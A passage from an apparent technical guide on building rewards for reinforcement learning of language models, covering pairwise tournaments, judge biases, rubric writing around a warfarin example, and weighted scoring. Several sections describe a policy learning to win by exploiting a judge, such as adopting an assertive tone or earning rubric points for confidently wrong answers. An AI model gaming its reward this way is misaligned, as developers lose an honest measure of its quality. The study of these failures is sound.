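|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best) | 1 | 0.500 | +1.34 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.333 | −0.167 | −0.45 |
| 3 (worst) | 0 | −0.500 | −1.34 |

Every group of four gets these same advantages, whatever its answers are like. In the earlier warfarin example, replies B and C earned 0.55 and 0.45, so their advantages were 0.2 and −0.2. Ranking more than doubles the size of both advantages, because it depends only on the order of the replies, not on how close their marks were. This loses useful information if the judge's marks were accurate, but little if they were mostly noise.

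### How much better is it?

Zhang and colleagues' main result is that ArenaRL outperformed ordinary GRPO by much more than the tournaments differed from one another. With groups of sixteen, the model trained with ArenaRL reached a win rate of 41.8% on travel planning. The same model trained with ordinary GRPO, with the same judge model scoring each answer separately, stayed at its starting rate of 16.4%.

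The two training runs differed in what the judge was given as well as in how it judged. GRPO's judge was given only the final answer, while ArenaRL's was given the whole trajectory. Because the test scored reasoning as well as answers, this may have given ArenaRL an advantage unrelated to comparison. Qwen3-Max was also both the judge in training and one of the two judges in the test. Zhang and colleagues found that the test verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, which suggests that the gain doesn't come only from fitting Qwen3-Max's preferences, but doesn't show how much of it comes from comparing answers.

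On research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of the time and GRPO 25.2%, counting only attempts that produced a valid answer. The ArenaRL model finished 99% of its reports. The GRPO model finished 17%, and it often failed because long searches overflowed its context. So the ArenaRL model also learned to finish in time, which matters a great deal to users but isn't a subtle difference between two good reports. On three writing benchmarks, where the models used no tools, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6.

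*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the JudgmentBench team) made a fairer comparison. Every method used the same judge, rubrics, data, number of rollouts and training steps, and only the way judgements became rewards differed. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, answered research questions using web search.

Their method shuffles eight rollouts and has the judge pick the better one in each of four pairs. The winners get a point and go on to the next round, until one rollout remains. One tournament takes seven judge calls and gives the champion three points, the runner-up two, the losing semi-finalists one each and the other four nothing. A strong rollout that meets the champion in the first round therefore scores no better than the worst in the group. ArenaRL spends seven comparisons on seeding to prevent this, while Tournament-GRPO shuffles again, repeats the tournament and adds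 up the points. These were the results after 600 steps:

| Reward from | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (average of five methods) | 8 | 11 hours | 39.0 |
| One tournament | 7 | 60 hours | 42.4 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 63 hours | 51.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 68 hours | 52.3 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73 hours | 46.3 |
| All pairs | 28 | 89 hours | 46.3 |

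Comparison does well here, but the results are inconsistent. After 1,100 steps, the best of ten tournament settings scored 55.1 and all-pairs comparison scored 50.6. GDPO, which uses separate scores but normalises each criterion before adding them up, scored within 0.2 points of all-pairs comparison and above four of the tournament settings. The score fell by six points when a fourth tournament was added, although an extra tournament should make the ranking more reliable. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences are probably luck. The number of judge calls is also a poor guide to training time, since training with one tournament took five times as long as training with separate scores.

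The advantage held when the judge changed. When a model not used in training re-graded the 600-step policies, every tournament version that Yang and colleagues tested beat every alternative. The tournament versions scored from 38.6 to 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for the best separate-score method. On a set of professional health questions the differences were small, with 52.5 for the best tournament setting and 50.6 for the best separate-score method.

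*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found modest gains under matched conditions, training Qwen3-8B on general requests. Ordinary GRPO averaged 54.8 over four benchmarks, compared with 57.8 for Tournament-GRPO, 58.6 for ArenaRL and 61.5 for a simpler method called Pairwise Rank. The gains were largest on AlpacaEval 2, which itself compares pairs of answers. On WritingBench, which marks answers against criteria, ArenaRL scored 61.7 and GRPO 62.0. A developer who only switches from marks to comparisons should probably expect a gain of a few points on tasks like these, rather than the 25 points of the travel experiment.

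### A confident tone can win the comparison

Comparing answers makes small differences visible, including irrelevant ones. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how easily irrelevant differences sway a judge. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and recorded which answer each of four open models preferred. They then told another model to make the losing answer sound more assertive, more learned and wordy, or more flattering, without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. In pairwise comparisons, the judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the order of the scores flipped only 9% of the time. The three kinds of rewriting worked about equally well.

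A switch isn't necessarily an error, because the judge's original preference may have been wrong. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the correct choice was known. Each prompt contained three formatting instructions that a program could check, and the judges had to decide only which answer followed them better. When an answer broke one or two of the instructions but sounded assertive, the judges became much less accurate at comparing answers, while their accuracy hardly changed when they marked each answer separately. The judges had been told to be objective and to disregard length.

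The judges also rarely declared a tie between two answers that both followed all the instructions. They did so in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, although the prompt allowed it. When they scored each answer separately, 85% to 93% of such pairs got equal scores. Separate scores are too coarse to reflect small improvements, but that also keeps a slightly more confident tone from changing them.

Some remedies target a single distraction, such as length. Lawyers in JudgmentBench tended to prefer the longer answer, and model judges often do the same. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reward for long winning answers. The shortest winner in a group gets the full reward, and a winner twice as long gets half. This discourages padding but doesn't address tone, and it penalises answers that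 need the extra words.

A broader remedy is to ask the judge about one criterion at a time. A confident tone is less likely to sway the judge when the question is "Which reply warns more clearly about bleeding?" than when it is "Which reply is better?" Shen and colleagues compare every pair of rollouts under each of three to five criteria, and their policy had the highest average in the tests described above, at 63.0. This takes 84 to 140 judge calls for eight rollouts. Asking about all the criteria in a single call per pair takes only 28, and that version scored 62.2.

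### Agreement is not accuracy

A study of personal advice seems to point the other way. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to comfort or challenge people as the situation required. They used human replies from Reddit as a guide, and two model judges, Gemma and Qwen, assessed how closely the model's replies matched the human ones in approach. The judges could rate the human reply and the model's reply separately on two scales, one for how comforting the reply was and one for how far it supported the person's own judgement and a realistic view. Or they could compare the two replies directly and rate the difference.

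Kumar and colleagues checked how often Gemma and Qwen agreed on which of two candidate replies was closer to the human reply, using 300 situations with six candidates each. The two judges agreed on 74.6% of pairs when they rated candidates separately and 87.7% when they compared them directly. The researchers estimate that separate ratings would need about seven judge calls per candidate to be as reliable as direct comparison is with fewer than two. This result applies to a reply's approach, not its quality, and the judges' separate marks for quality were already more consistent than their separate ratings of approach.

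High agreement can also come from a shared mistake. Suppose two judges each pick the better of two answers 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated. They'll agree on 62.5% of pairs, because both are right on 56.25% and both wrong on 6.25%. If instead both always pick the longer answer, they'll agree on every pair but be right only as often as the longer answer is better. Tripathi's judges, from two model families, were all swayed by an assertive tone. So the rise from 0.746 to 0.877 could reflect better judgement or a shared preference, and only checking against an outside standard can show which.

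Kumar and colleagues used the majority rankings of human raters as their standard. Comparisons matched these rankings 73% of the time and separate ratings 63% to 69%, so comparing improved accuracy, but less than it improved agreement. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) used a stricter standard, a formula that gives the true reward for a simulated lander. Two language models judged descriptions of the lander, and both were more accurate when they compared descriptions than when they scored them. The stronger judge gained more because it gave so many descriptions either 0 or 9 that half of the pairs derived from its scores were ties. Even this standard was imperfect, since many of the apparent errors arose where the formula rewarded details that the judges' instructions hadn't mentioned.

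These findings are compatible with Tripathi's. Comparison did better when Kumar and colleagues and *Ordinal Credit Assignment* tested judges on ordinary answers, but worse when Tripathi and colleagues tested them on answers altered to win. Training starts with ordinary answers but rewards whatever wins, so the policy may learn to use the assertive tone. Kumar and colleagues saw a hint of this without any training. When Gemma picked the best of 64 replies in each situation, its own marks for quality rose, but Qwen's marks for the same replies rose only 56% as much.

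### Order effects and circular verdicts

A judge's choice also depends on the order of the two answers. When Jia and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of texts with the better one first in half the pairs, it favoured the first text about 60% of the time. A training run that always put the same rollout first would reward that rollout for its position in the prompt.

The standard remedy is to judge every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, but developers then have to decide what to do when the verdicts conflict. ArenaRL adds up the scores from both readings, so a strong preference in one order outweighs a weak one in the other. Cao and colleagues treat a conflict as a tie and leave both rollouts out of the update. They split the group into random pairs, so eight rollouts need four comparisons and eight judge calls, no more than scoring each rollout separately would. Jia and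 colleagues instead trained the judge on every pair in both orders.

Newer judges still sometimes change their preferences when the order of the answers is reversed. In *RARE* (2026), which compared video scripts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept over 80% of theirs. A rule that drops conflicting verdicts would therefore get no signal from up to a fifth of the pairs. Those are likely to be the closest pairs, where the signal would have been weak anyway. Reversing the order doesn't help against distraction, though, because an assertive answer can win from either position. Tripathi and colleagues combined both orders in all their comparisons and still found the 35%.

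Verdicts can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Tripathi and colleagues found such circles in 7.6% of samples with a large Llama model as judge and in 10.8% with a small one. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a circle, since A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. In a round robin, each answer wins once and loses once, so all three get the same score and training treats them alike. In a knockout, the winner depends on the draw. C wins if A and B meet first, because A beats B and then loses to C, but A wins if B and C meet first.

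Random noise causes some of the circles, and repeating a comparison can reduce them. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats all the verdicts on a group as one network and looks for the most consistent ordering. This outperformed ordinary pairwise methods on three benchmarks. The paper also found that the share of circular verdicts is separate from a judge's accuracy. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a circle, so a ranking without circles can still be wrong.

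### Ranks have no absolute level

Suppose all four replies to the warfarin question say that ibuprofen is safe. A judge that recognizes the error can still rank them, perhaps by how strongly they recommend seeing a doctor. The best of the four gets an advantage of +1.34, just as the best of four excellent replies would, so training makes the whole reply more likely, including its dangerous advice. If the judge had scored each reply separately, it might have given all four 0.1, and the group would have had no effect on training.

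Ranking bad answers can help, because it rewards the least bad attempt and a policy can improve by small steps. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on a travel-search task without first showing it any examples. It began with a score of 0, so nearly all its early attempts must have been poor, but by step 160 it had reached 71%.

But the rewards can't show whether such progress is happening. In ArenaRL, every group's rewards average exactly one half throughout training. Yang and colleagues point out that their tournament rewards can't show when training has converged either, so they relied on an outside benchmark.

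A fixed reference answer would restore an absolute measure of quality, since a rising win rate against it would mean that the policy was improving. But the reference has to be about as good as the policy's own answers. *QUEST* first scored each report separately, and the scores bunched near the top. It then compared each report with one from a stronger model. The judge answered "lose" almost every time, so nearly all the rewards were zero. If the reference were too weak, every rollout would win.

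Checking replies against a criterion they must meet gives an absolute measure of quality without a reference answer. If the criterion is "Warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding", all four dangerous replies fail it. Adding the same failing score to all four rewards wouldn't change the advantages, but the developer would know that the policy isn't giving the warning and could leave the group out of the update.

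## Writing a rubric

A judge can check for the bleeding warning only if the rubric includes it. The rubric's writer has to work out what a good answer to the prompt needs, then word each requirement so that a judge who knows less than the writer can apply it.

### From a request to a list

The woman on warfarin who asked whether she can take ibuprofen needs a way to ease her knee pain without a dangerous bleed, so a bare "no" would be a poor reply even though it answers her question. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) have their rubric writers read several model answers and restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any criteria. In their example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. Criteria based on a literal reading of the request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, and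 training on them would teach the model to ignore the evidence of fluency.

The next step is to list what a good reply contains and what it avoids. A first draft might include "Gives accurate safety information about the two drugs", which is too vague for a judge without knowledge of the interaction. A better version names the risk, as in "States that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding".

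*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion *constitutive* if it contains what the judge needs to know, and *presupposing* if it relies on the judge to supply that knowledge. The paper measures how well four judges agreed with a reference judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.72 on constitutive criteria and 0.61 on presupposing ones, though only 59 criteria in the sample were presupposing.

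The list also needs pruning so that criteria don't overlap. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians put one expected or prohibited behaviour in each criterion and never scored the same medical claim twice. If the warfarin rubric had one criterion for the bleeding warning and another for "explains why ibuprofen is risky for her", a single sentence would earn points under both.

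A rubric for the warfarin question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | +5 |
| Tells her not to take ibuprofen unless the clinician who manages her warfarin agrees | +5 |
| Names a safer option to discuss with her doctor or pharmacist, such as paracetamol or a cold pack | +3 |
| Names at least two signs of internal bleeding, such as black stools or vomiting blood | +3 |
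| Asks what other medicines she takes | +2 |
| Recommends another anti-inflammatory painkiller, such as naproxen or aspirin, as a safe substitute | −5 |

### Weights and penalties

The points follow the scale in *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), where a clinician weights each criterion from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical) by its clinical impact. A second clinician then reviews the weights and looks for missing criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, instead counts all criteria equally, so missing an emergency lowers the score no more than leaving out a courtesy.

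The last row of the table is a negative criterion. Naproxen and aspirin also raise the risk of bleeding with warfarin. Suppose a reply warns her off ibuprofen, lists the signs of bleeding, asks about her other medicines and then recommends naproxen. Without the last row, it would earn 15 of the 18 available points despite recommending another dangerous drug. The penalty lowers its score to 10.

Negative criteria are easy to word badly. Gunjal and colleagues print a sample rubric for a question about a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic and who needs sodium bicarbonate. One criterion, worth −1, is titled "Avoid Overcorrection Risk", but its text describes the fault to be avoided, an answer that gives only the full calculated dose and "does not mention the risks" of correcting too fast. When Gunjal and colleagues added up criteria by formula, they gave credit for every negative criterion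 that an answer met, because they assumed wording like "avoids misinformation". If the text of this criterion is read literally, that formula would reward an answer for omitting the warning. It would be clearer to title the criterion after the fault, "Recommends giving the full calculated dose in the first four hours", and deduct points when the judge finds it.

### Trying the draft on real answers

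Mehta and colleagues test each criterion before using it. The rubric writer grades an answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. The writers fixed the criterion by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words. For the warfarin rubric, one could delete the sentence about bleeding, leave in the general advice to see a doctor, and check that the judge no longer awards the five points.

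Every criterion in a rubric can pass this test and the rubric can still rank answers badly. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. Clinicians read three to five AI-written notes on the same consultation, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. A model then used it to score both notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

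Only about half of the 5,797 drafts passed, so even an expert's rubric often fails to reproduce that expert's preference when a model applies it. The clinicians found it hardest to write criteria for treatment plans, who said what, and patients' emotions.

Passing doesn't guarantee much either, because the clinicians had seen both test notes before they wrote the rubric. For each case, Shah and colleagues used accepted rubrics from two clinicians to rank the same ten notes. Typical agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, depending on the version of the note-writing system.

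Each accepted rubric took about 18 minutes of clinician time, far less than the two hours assumed in the earlier estimate. At the lawyers' pace of 1.92 minutes per comparison, using such a rubric for ten gradings would save more time than it took to write. But these rubrics typically had five criteria and were used to check whether a note recorded a consultation faithfully, which is simpler than judging a legal memo.

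### How finely to split

A judge can't give a clear yes or no to a criterion like "Warns about bleeding, lists the signs and offers an alternative" if the answer does only two of the three. Splitting it into three criteria solves this. Chen and colleagues call each of these criteria *atomic*, meaning that the judge decides whether an answer does something rather than how well it does it.

Rubrics can also have too many criteria. In a pilot for ClinConsensus, short rubrics missed core content and long ones spread the score over minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, so the benchmark uses 30. In ComplexConstraints, Mehta and colleagues' collection of dense professional requests, each prompt has between 10 and 40 criteria, with a median of 19.

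Mehta and colleagues have a more serious objection to excessive splitting, which is that it trains a model towards confidently wrong answers that resemble right ones. Their rule, "maximum viable atomicity", is to stop splitting at the smallest unit that still means something. They don't give a worked example, but the bicarbonate rubric provides one.

The standard formula gives a total of 780 units for this patient. The reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula, 3 for showing the steps, 3 for using the patient's data and 2 for interpreting a blood measurement. It also gives 5 points for the safe dose and 4 for explaining why the first dose should be partial. Consider two answers, leaving the muddled negative criterion aside:

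| Answer | Points out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Does all the arithmetic, then recommends the full 780 | 13 |
| Recommends 150 and explains why, without the arithmetic | 9 |

A strict judge might withhold the 3 points for the steps, because that criterion also mentions the adjusted dose. Even then, the reply with the overdose would win by 10 to 9. Merging the pieces into "Calculates a total of 780 and recommends giving only about 150 of it in the first four hours" fixes this, because a reply then earns nothing for the arithmetic unless it also recommends a safe dose. The signs of bleeding in the warfarin rubric can stay separate, because they are useful to the woman whatever else the reply contains.

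Mehta and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 of their prompts. The share of criteria it met on unseen prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, and the model also improved on two outside benchmarks. They did only one run, which tested their rubrics as a whole rather than the rule about splitting on its own.

### Criteria written without seeing an answer

The simplest way to get a rubric is to give a model the prompt and ask for criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that this can be worse than having no rubric. The paper tested GPT-4o on choosing the better of two answers, using JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and PPE, which records human preferences between chatbot answers.

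| Criteria given to the judge | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Also split and filtered | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Also weighted to discount overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Criteria written from the prompt alone lowered the judge's accuracy by about 12 points on both benchmarks, compared with using no rubric. Criteria written after reading sample answers raised accuracy above the no-rubric level on JudgeBench but left it slightly below that level on PPE.

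In the full method, a model drafts criteria after reading eight sample answers. If more than two answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For instance, if six answers mention bleeding, the model might replace that criterion with one for mentioning stomach bleeding and another for explaining that even a few days of ibuprofen carry a risk. One filter removes criteria that duplicate others, and a second removes criteria that favour answers from a weak model, Llama3-8B, over answers from GPT-4o. The process stops after a set number of rejections (15 in these experiments). On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

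This splitting rule depends on how many answers pass, while Mehta and colleagues' rule depends on what the pieces mean, so the two can conflict. If most answers to the bicarbonate question gave the right dose, the pass-count rule would split that criterion even if its parts were worthless on their own. The filter against weak answers offers some protection, but it relies on the stronger model being better in every respect. If GPT-4o failed to ask about other medicines more often than Llama3-8B did, the filter would throw out a good criterion.

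### Where the criteria come from

*HealthBench*, OpenAI's set of health conversations, is the best-known collection of expert-written rubrics. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Models generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make models fail. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes how each criterion has a positive or negative point value.

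Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts on 34 criteria that recur across HealthBench conversations. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Criteria that called for a value judgement caused more disagreement than factual ones, but this also explained very little of the variation. Most of the variation was specific to the case, so better wording of the criteria can remove only a small part of the disagreement.

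Expert time is the main cost of writing a rubric. Shah and colleagues estimate that a rubric costs about $29.50 when a clinician writes it and $0.02 when OpenAI's model o3 does. On notes from earlier versions of their system, o3's rubrics agreed with clinicians' rubrics less than clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. On the later, better notes, o3's rubrics agreed with clinicians' at least as well as clinicians' agreed with each other, partly because agreement between clinicians had fallen.

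A compromise is to have a model draft the criteria and experts edit them. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote on each drafted criterion and suggest changes, keeping those that at least two approve. This takes less time than writing from scratch, but experts judging a list of criteria may not notice what is missing from it.

Gunjal and colleagues gave a model the question and a reference answer and asked it for 7 to 20 criteria. The only expertise this uses is in the reference answer, which may already exist. The reference helps, since a policy trained on these rubrics scored 35.9% on HealthBench, compared with 32.0% for one trained on rubrics written without a reference and 34.8% for one trained on rubrics written by physicians.

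But a reference answer with little detail provides little material for a rubric. One of the chemistry questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. The rubric has seven criteria, so the model must have supplied most of the content. One criterion requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" copied from the question. Criteria based on a detailed reference, on the other hand, may penalise a good answer that takes another approach.

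Rubrics can also draw on expertise already recorded in published research. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model read a paper and write a research goal, a reference solution and 15 criteria for a good plan. The model had to include only essential features and leave out numerical results that nobody could have predicted. A second model kept the best ten criteria. Goel and colleagues did this for 6,872 machine-learning papers, and collected further sets from medicine and other sciences. Experts reviewed a sample from machine learning and judged 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan.

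A paper describes one approach, though, and others might have worked. In one sample, the goal is to improve the instructions that language models receive for using software tools. One criterion requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools. Another requires the plan to decide when to stop by comparing successive versions of the instructions. These look like features of the paper's solution, and a plan that reached the goal another way would lose both points.

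Goel and colleagues also trained a model on these criteria, along with seven general guidelines. Experts preferred its plans to the original model's 70% of the time, but found them more feasible in only 36% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 44%. Goel and colleagues suspect that the grading model applied the guideline on cost and effort badly.

When experts can say which answer is better but not why, a model can try to infer the criteria from their choices. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025; first published as *Auto-Rubric*) used pairs of answers with a known winner. For each pair, a model proposed criteria that might explain the choice. If a judge using those criteria picked the wrong answer, the model revised them, up to ten times. The method then kept the criteria that overlapped least and stopped after 70 pairs, when new pairs added little.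 This left about 60 criteria grouped under five headings.

With these criteria, Qwen3-8B chose the better answer 80.9% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench2, up from 74.4% without them. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.2%. Another reward model from the same series reached 86.5%, so large datasets can still give better results. Making 70 comparisons at the lawyers' pace would take just over two hours.

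However, the resulting criteria are general. On RM-Bench, another test of judges, they raised a larger judge's accuracy by 6.6 points for chat but by only 2 to 3 points for mathematics and code. Xie and colleagues caution that criteria learned from general chat may miss what matters in specialised fields, and such data would not produce a criterion about warfarin. A criterion can also predict people's choices without being the reason for them. If the lawyers in JudgmentBench just preferred longer memos, a model might wrongly conclude that they valued thoroughness.

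### The prompt sets limits on the rubric

Some prompts are too open for a good rubric. No list of criteria can cover every good answer to "explain machine learning", so the writer has to use vague criteria or make arbitrary demands. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that made arbitrary demands in its rubric for a request to build a web form for editing a user profile. It required particular data fields and a particular function name, although a good form could do without them.

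Narrowing the prompt can make the rubric worse, because every sampled answer may fail it. One user had asked what testosterone level is safe for men. Zhang and colleagues told a model to make the question more specific, and the new version asked for the upper limit of the normal range in the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline. The criteria required the exact figure and the attribution. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so the group would have provided no training signal. The guideline exists, but the policy would have had to recall the figure from memory. In another case, the rewritten question was about what a customer had demanded in a complaint email that nobody had supplied. The criteria gave credit for saying that the email was unavailable, and again every answer failed.

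Zhang and colleagues address this by deciding what the answer should contain before narrowing the question. They collect key points from the answers of four stronger models, choose one or two of them, and have a model write a scenario that includes the facts needed to reach them. The testosterone question became a case in which a sports doctor reviews a powerlifter with an unusually high reading. The new criteria included ruling out natural causes and considering outside sources of the hormone. Ten of the 13 criteria distinguished among the four sampled answers.

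They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on several versions of the same data and tested it on the difficult prompts in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests:

| Training data | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 71.0 |
| Original prompts with rubrics | 68.6 |
| Scenarios written without key points | 73.6 |
| Scenarios with key points, criteria written without seeing the policy's answers | 71.1 |
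| Full method | 76.5 |

Training on the original prompts made the model slightly worse. The last two rows also support Shen and colleagues' finding that a rubric writer should see real answers before writing. Here, the useful answers came from the policy.

Missing details in a prompt also make answers harder for people to grade. Borgohain and Mariathas found that when a HealthBench conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, the odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the woman's ibuprofen dose and her other medicines to the warfarin prompt might help the graders as well as the rubric writer.

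The drawback is that the policy trains on questions that users didn't ask. Someone who wants to know a safe testosterone level is rarely a sports doctor reading a powerlifter's blood test, and may not mention the facts that the scenario supplies. The Arena-Hard result suggests that the training carries over to ordinary requests, but the model's score for following strict formatting instructions fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

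## Grading answers and combining the verdicts into a reward

Once a prompt has a rubric, a judge can decide which criteria each rollout meets. The developer has to choose how the judge gives these verdicts and how to combine them into a reward.

### The weighted sum

The usual method is to add up points. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics that uses the standard formula:

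$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Only the numerator includes penalties, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalty earns 1. Negative totals count as 0.

Take a shortened version of the warfarin rubric and two replies:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
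|---|---|---|---|
| States that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | +5 | yes | yes |
| Names a safer option, such as paracetamol | +3 | yes | no |
| Asks what other medicines she takes | +2 | yes | no |
| Recommends naproxen or aspirin as a safe substitute | −5 | yes | no |
| Total | | 5 | 5 |
| Reward (total divided by 10) | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Reply A is thorough, but it might lead the woman to take naproxen, another drug that can cause bleeding. Reply B gives little detail but is harmless. Because the two replies have the same reward, GRPO gives them the same advantage. If the other replies in the group score lower, training makes the naproxen advice more likely. Raising the penalty to 8 points would lower A's reward to 0.2, but A would then tie with a reply that only asks about her other medicines.

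Such ties are fairly common. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that in groups of eight answers, 5.8% of pairs had equal rewards on medical prompts and 20.6% on science prompts.

Dividing by the positive total puts prompts with long and short rubrics on the same scale. Every reply in a group has the same divisor, though, so it cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The scaling matters more in recipes that skip that step, where a rubric with many points would otherwise change the policy more than one with few.

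### One call or many

The judge can assess all the criteria in a single call or use a separate call for each one. With 19 criteria, the median in Mehta and colleagues' collection, a batch of 2,048 answers needs 2,048 calls with the first method and almost 39,000 with the second.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the extra calls improve accuracy. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on the criteria an answer meets and its accuracy on the criteria the answer fails, so guessing gives 50%. It also tested asking the judge to reason before giving a verdict.

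| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| All criteria in one call, with reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One call per criterion, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One call per criterion, with reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% |

The way Pan and colleagues built the test probably exaggerates the benefit of separate calls. They first had four models grade each list in a single call and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. For the easier part of the test, they then treated a verdict as correct if all four models agreed on it when grading one criterion at a time. So the test concentrates on cases where single-call grading had trouble, and part of its answer key comes from separate calls. (People who checked a sample of 160 verdicts agreed with the key 85% of the time.)

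Separate calls with reasoning also brought different judges' scores closer together. When three judges graded the same answers in single calls without reasoning, their overall scores ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate calls and reasoning, the range was 62% to 74%.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for having a judge that compares two rollouts return a separate verdict on each criterion. If one overall verdict reflects $K$ equally weighted criteria, a difference on any single criterion has only $1/K$ of the effect it would have on a separate verdict, and the overall verdict carries only $1/K^2$ as much information about that difference, or a hundredth as much with ten criteria. But judging ten criteria separately takes ten verdicts instead of one. Under the same assumptions, ten independent overall verdicts would measure the average difference across the criteria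 just as well. The advantage of separate verdicts is therefore that they show which criteria an answer failed.

### Yes, no or somewhere in between

A judge can also grade each criterion on a scale. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) call yes-or-no checklists easy to add up but coarse, and see scales that describe each level in words as a compromise. For example, a level for "mentions bleeding but not how serious it can be" would separate replies that a yes-or-no criterion scores the same.

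However, judges have trouble choosing the exact level on a scale. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, and it gave the right yes-or-no verdict on factual accuracy 87% of the time. On four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the right level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. The test had only one yes-or-no criterion, so we can't tell whether the format or the subject made the difference.

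A third option is to keep the question yes-or-no but award points in proportion to the probability that the judge assigns to "yes". A vague warning about bleeding might then get a probability of 0.6 and earn three of the five points.

### What a training run costs

Rao and Callison-Burch used their toolkit to train Qwen3-4B to follow complex instructions, grading answers against an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria per prompt. Judging 12,800 answers (50 training steps, each with 32 prompts and eight answers per prompt) cost about $12, or about a tenth of a cent per answer. A lawyer's grading in JudgmentBench cost $15.80, though for longer work.

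The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30. Rao and Callison-Burch treat this gain as only descriptive, because they measured ten checkpoints on those prompts and reported the best one. The highest of ten noisy measurements is likely to be too high. Judging by the effect size they report, even if none of the ten checkpoints were better than the original model, the best would typically score about 0.02 higher by chance. When they generated new answers and used a different judge, the gain was 0.023, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.243). The run shows that rubric grading can be cheap, but it's weak evidence that the training worked.

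### Letting the judge do the weighing

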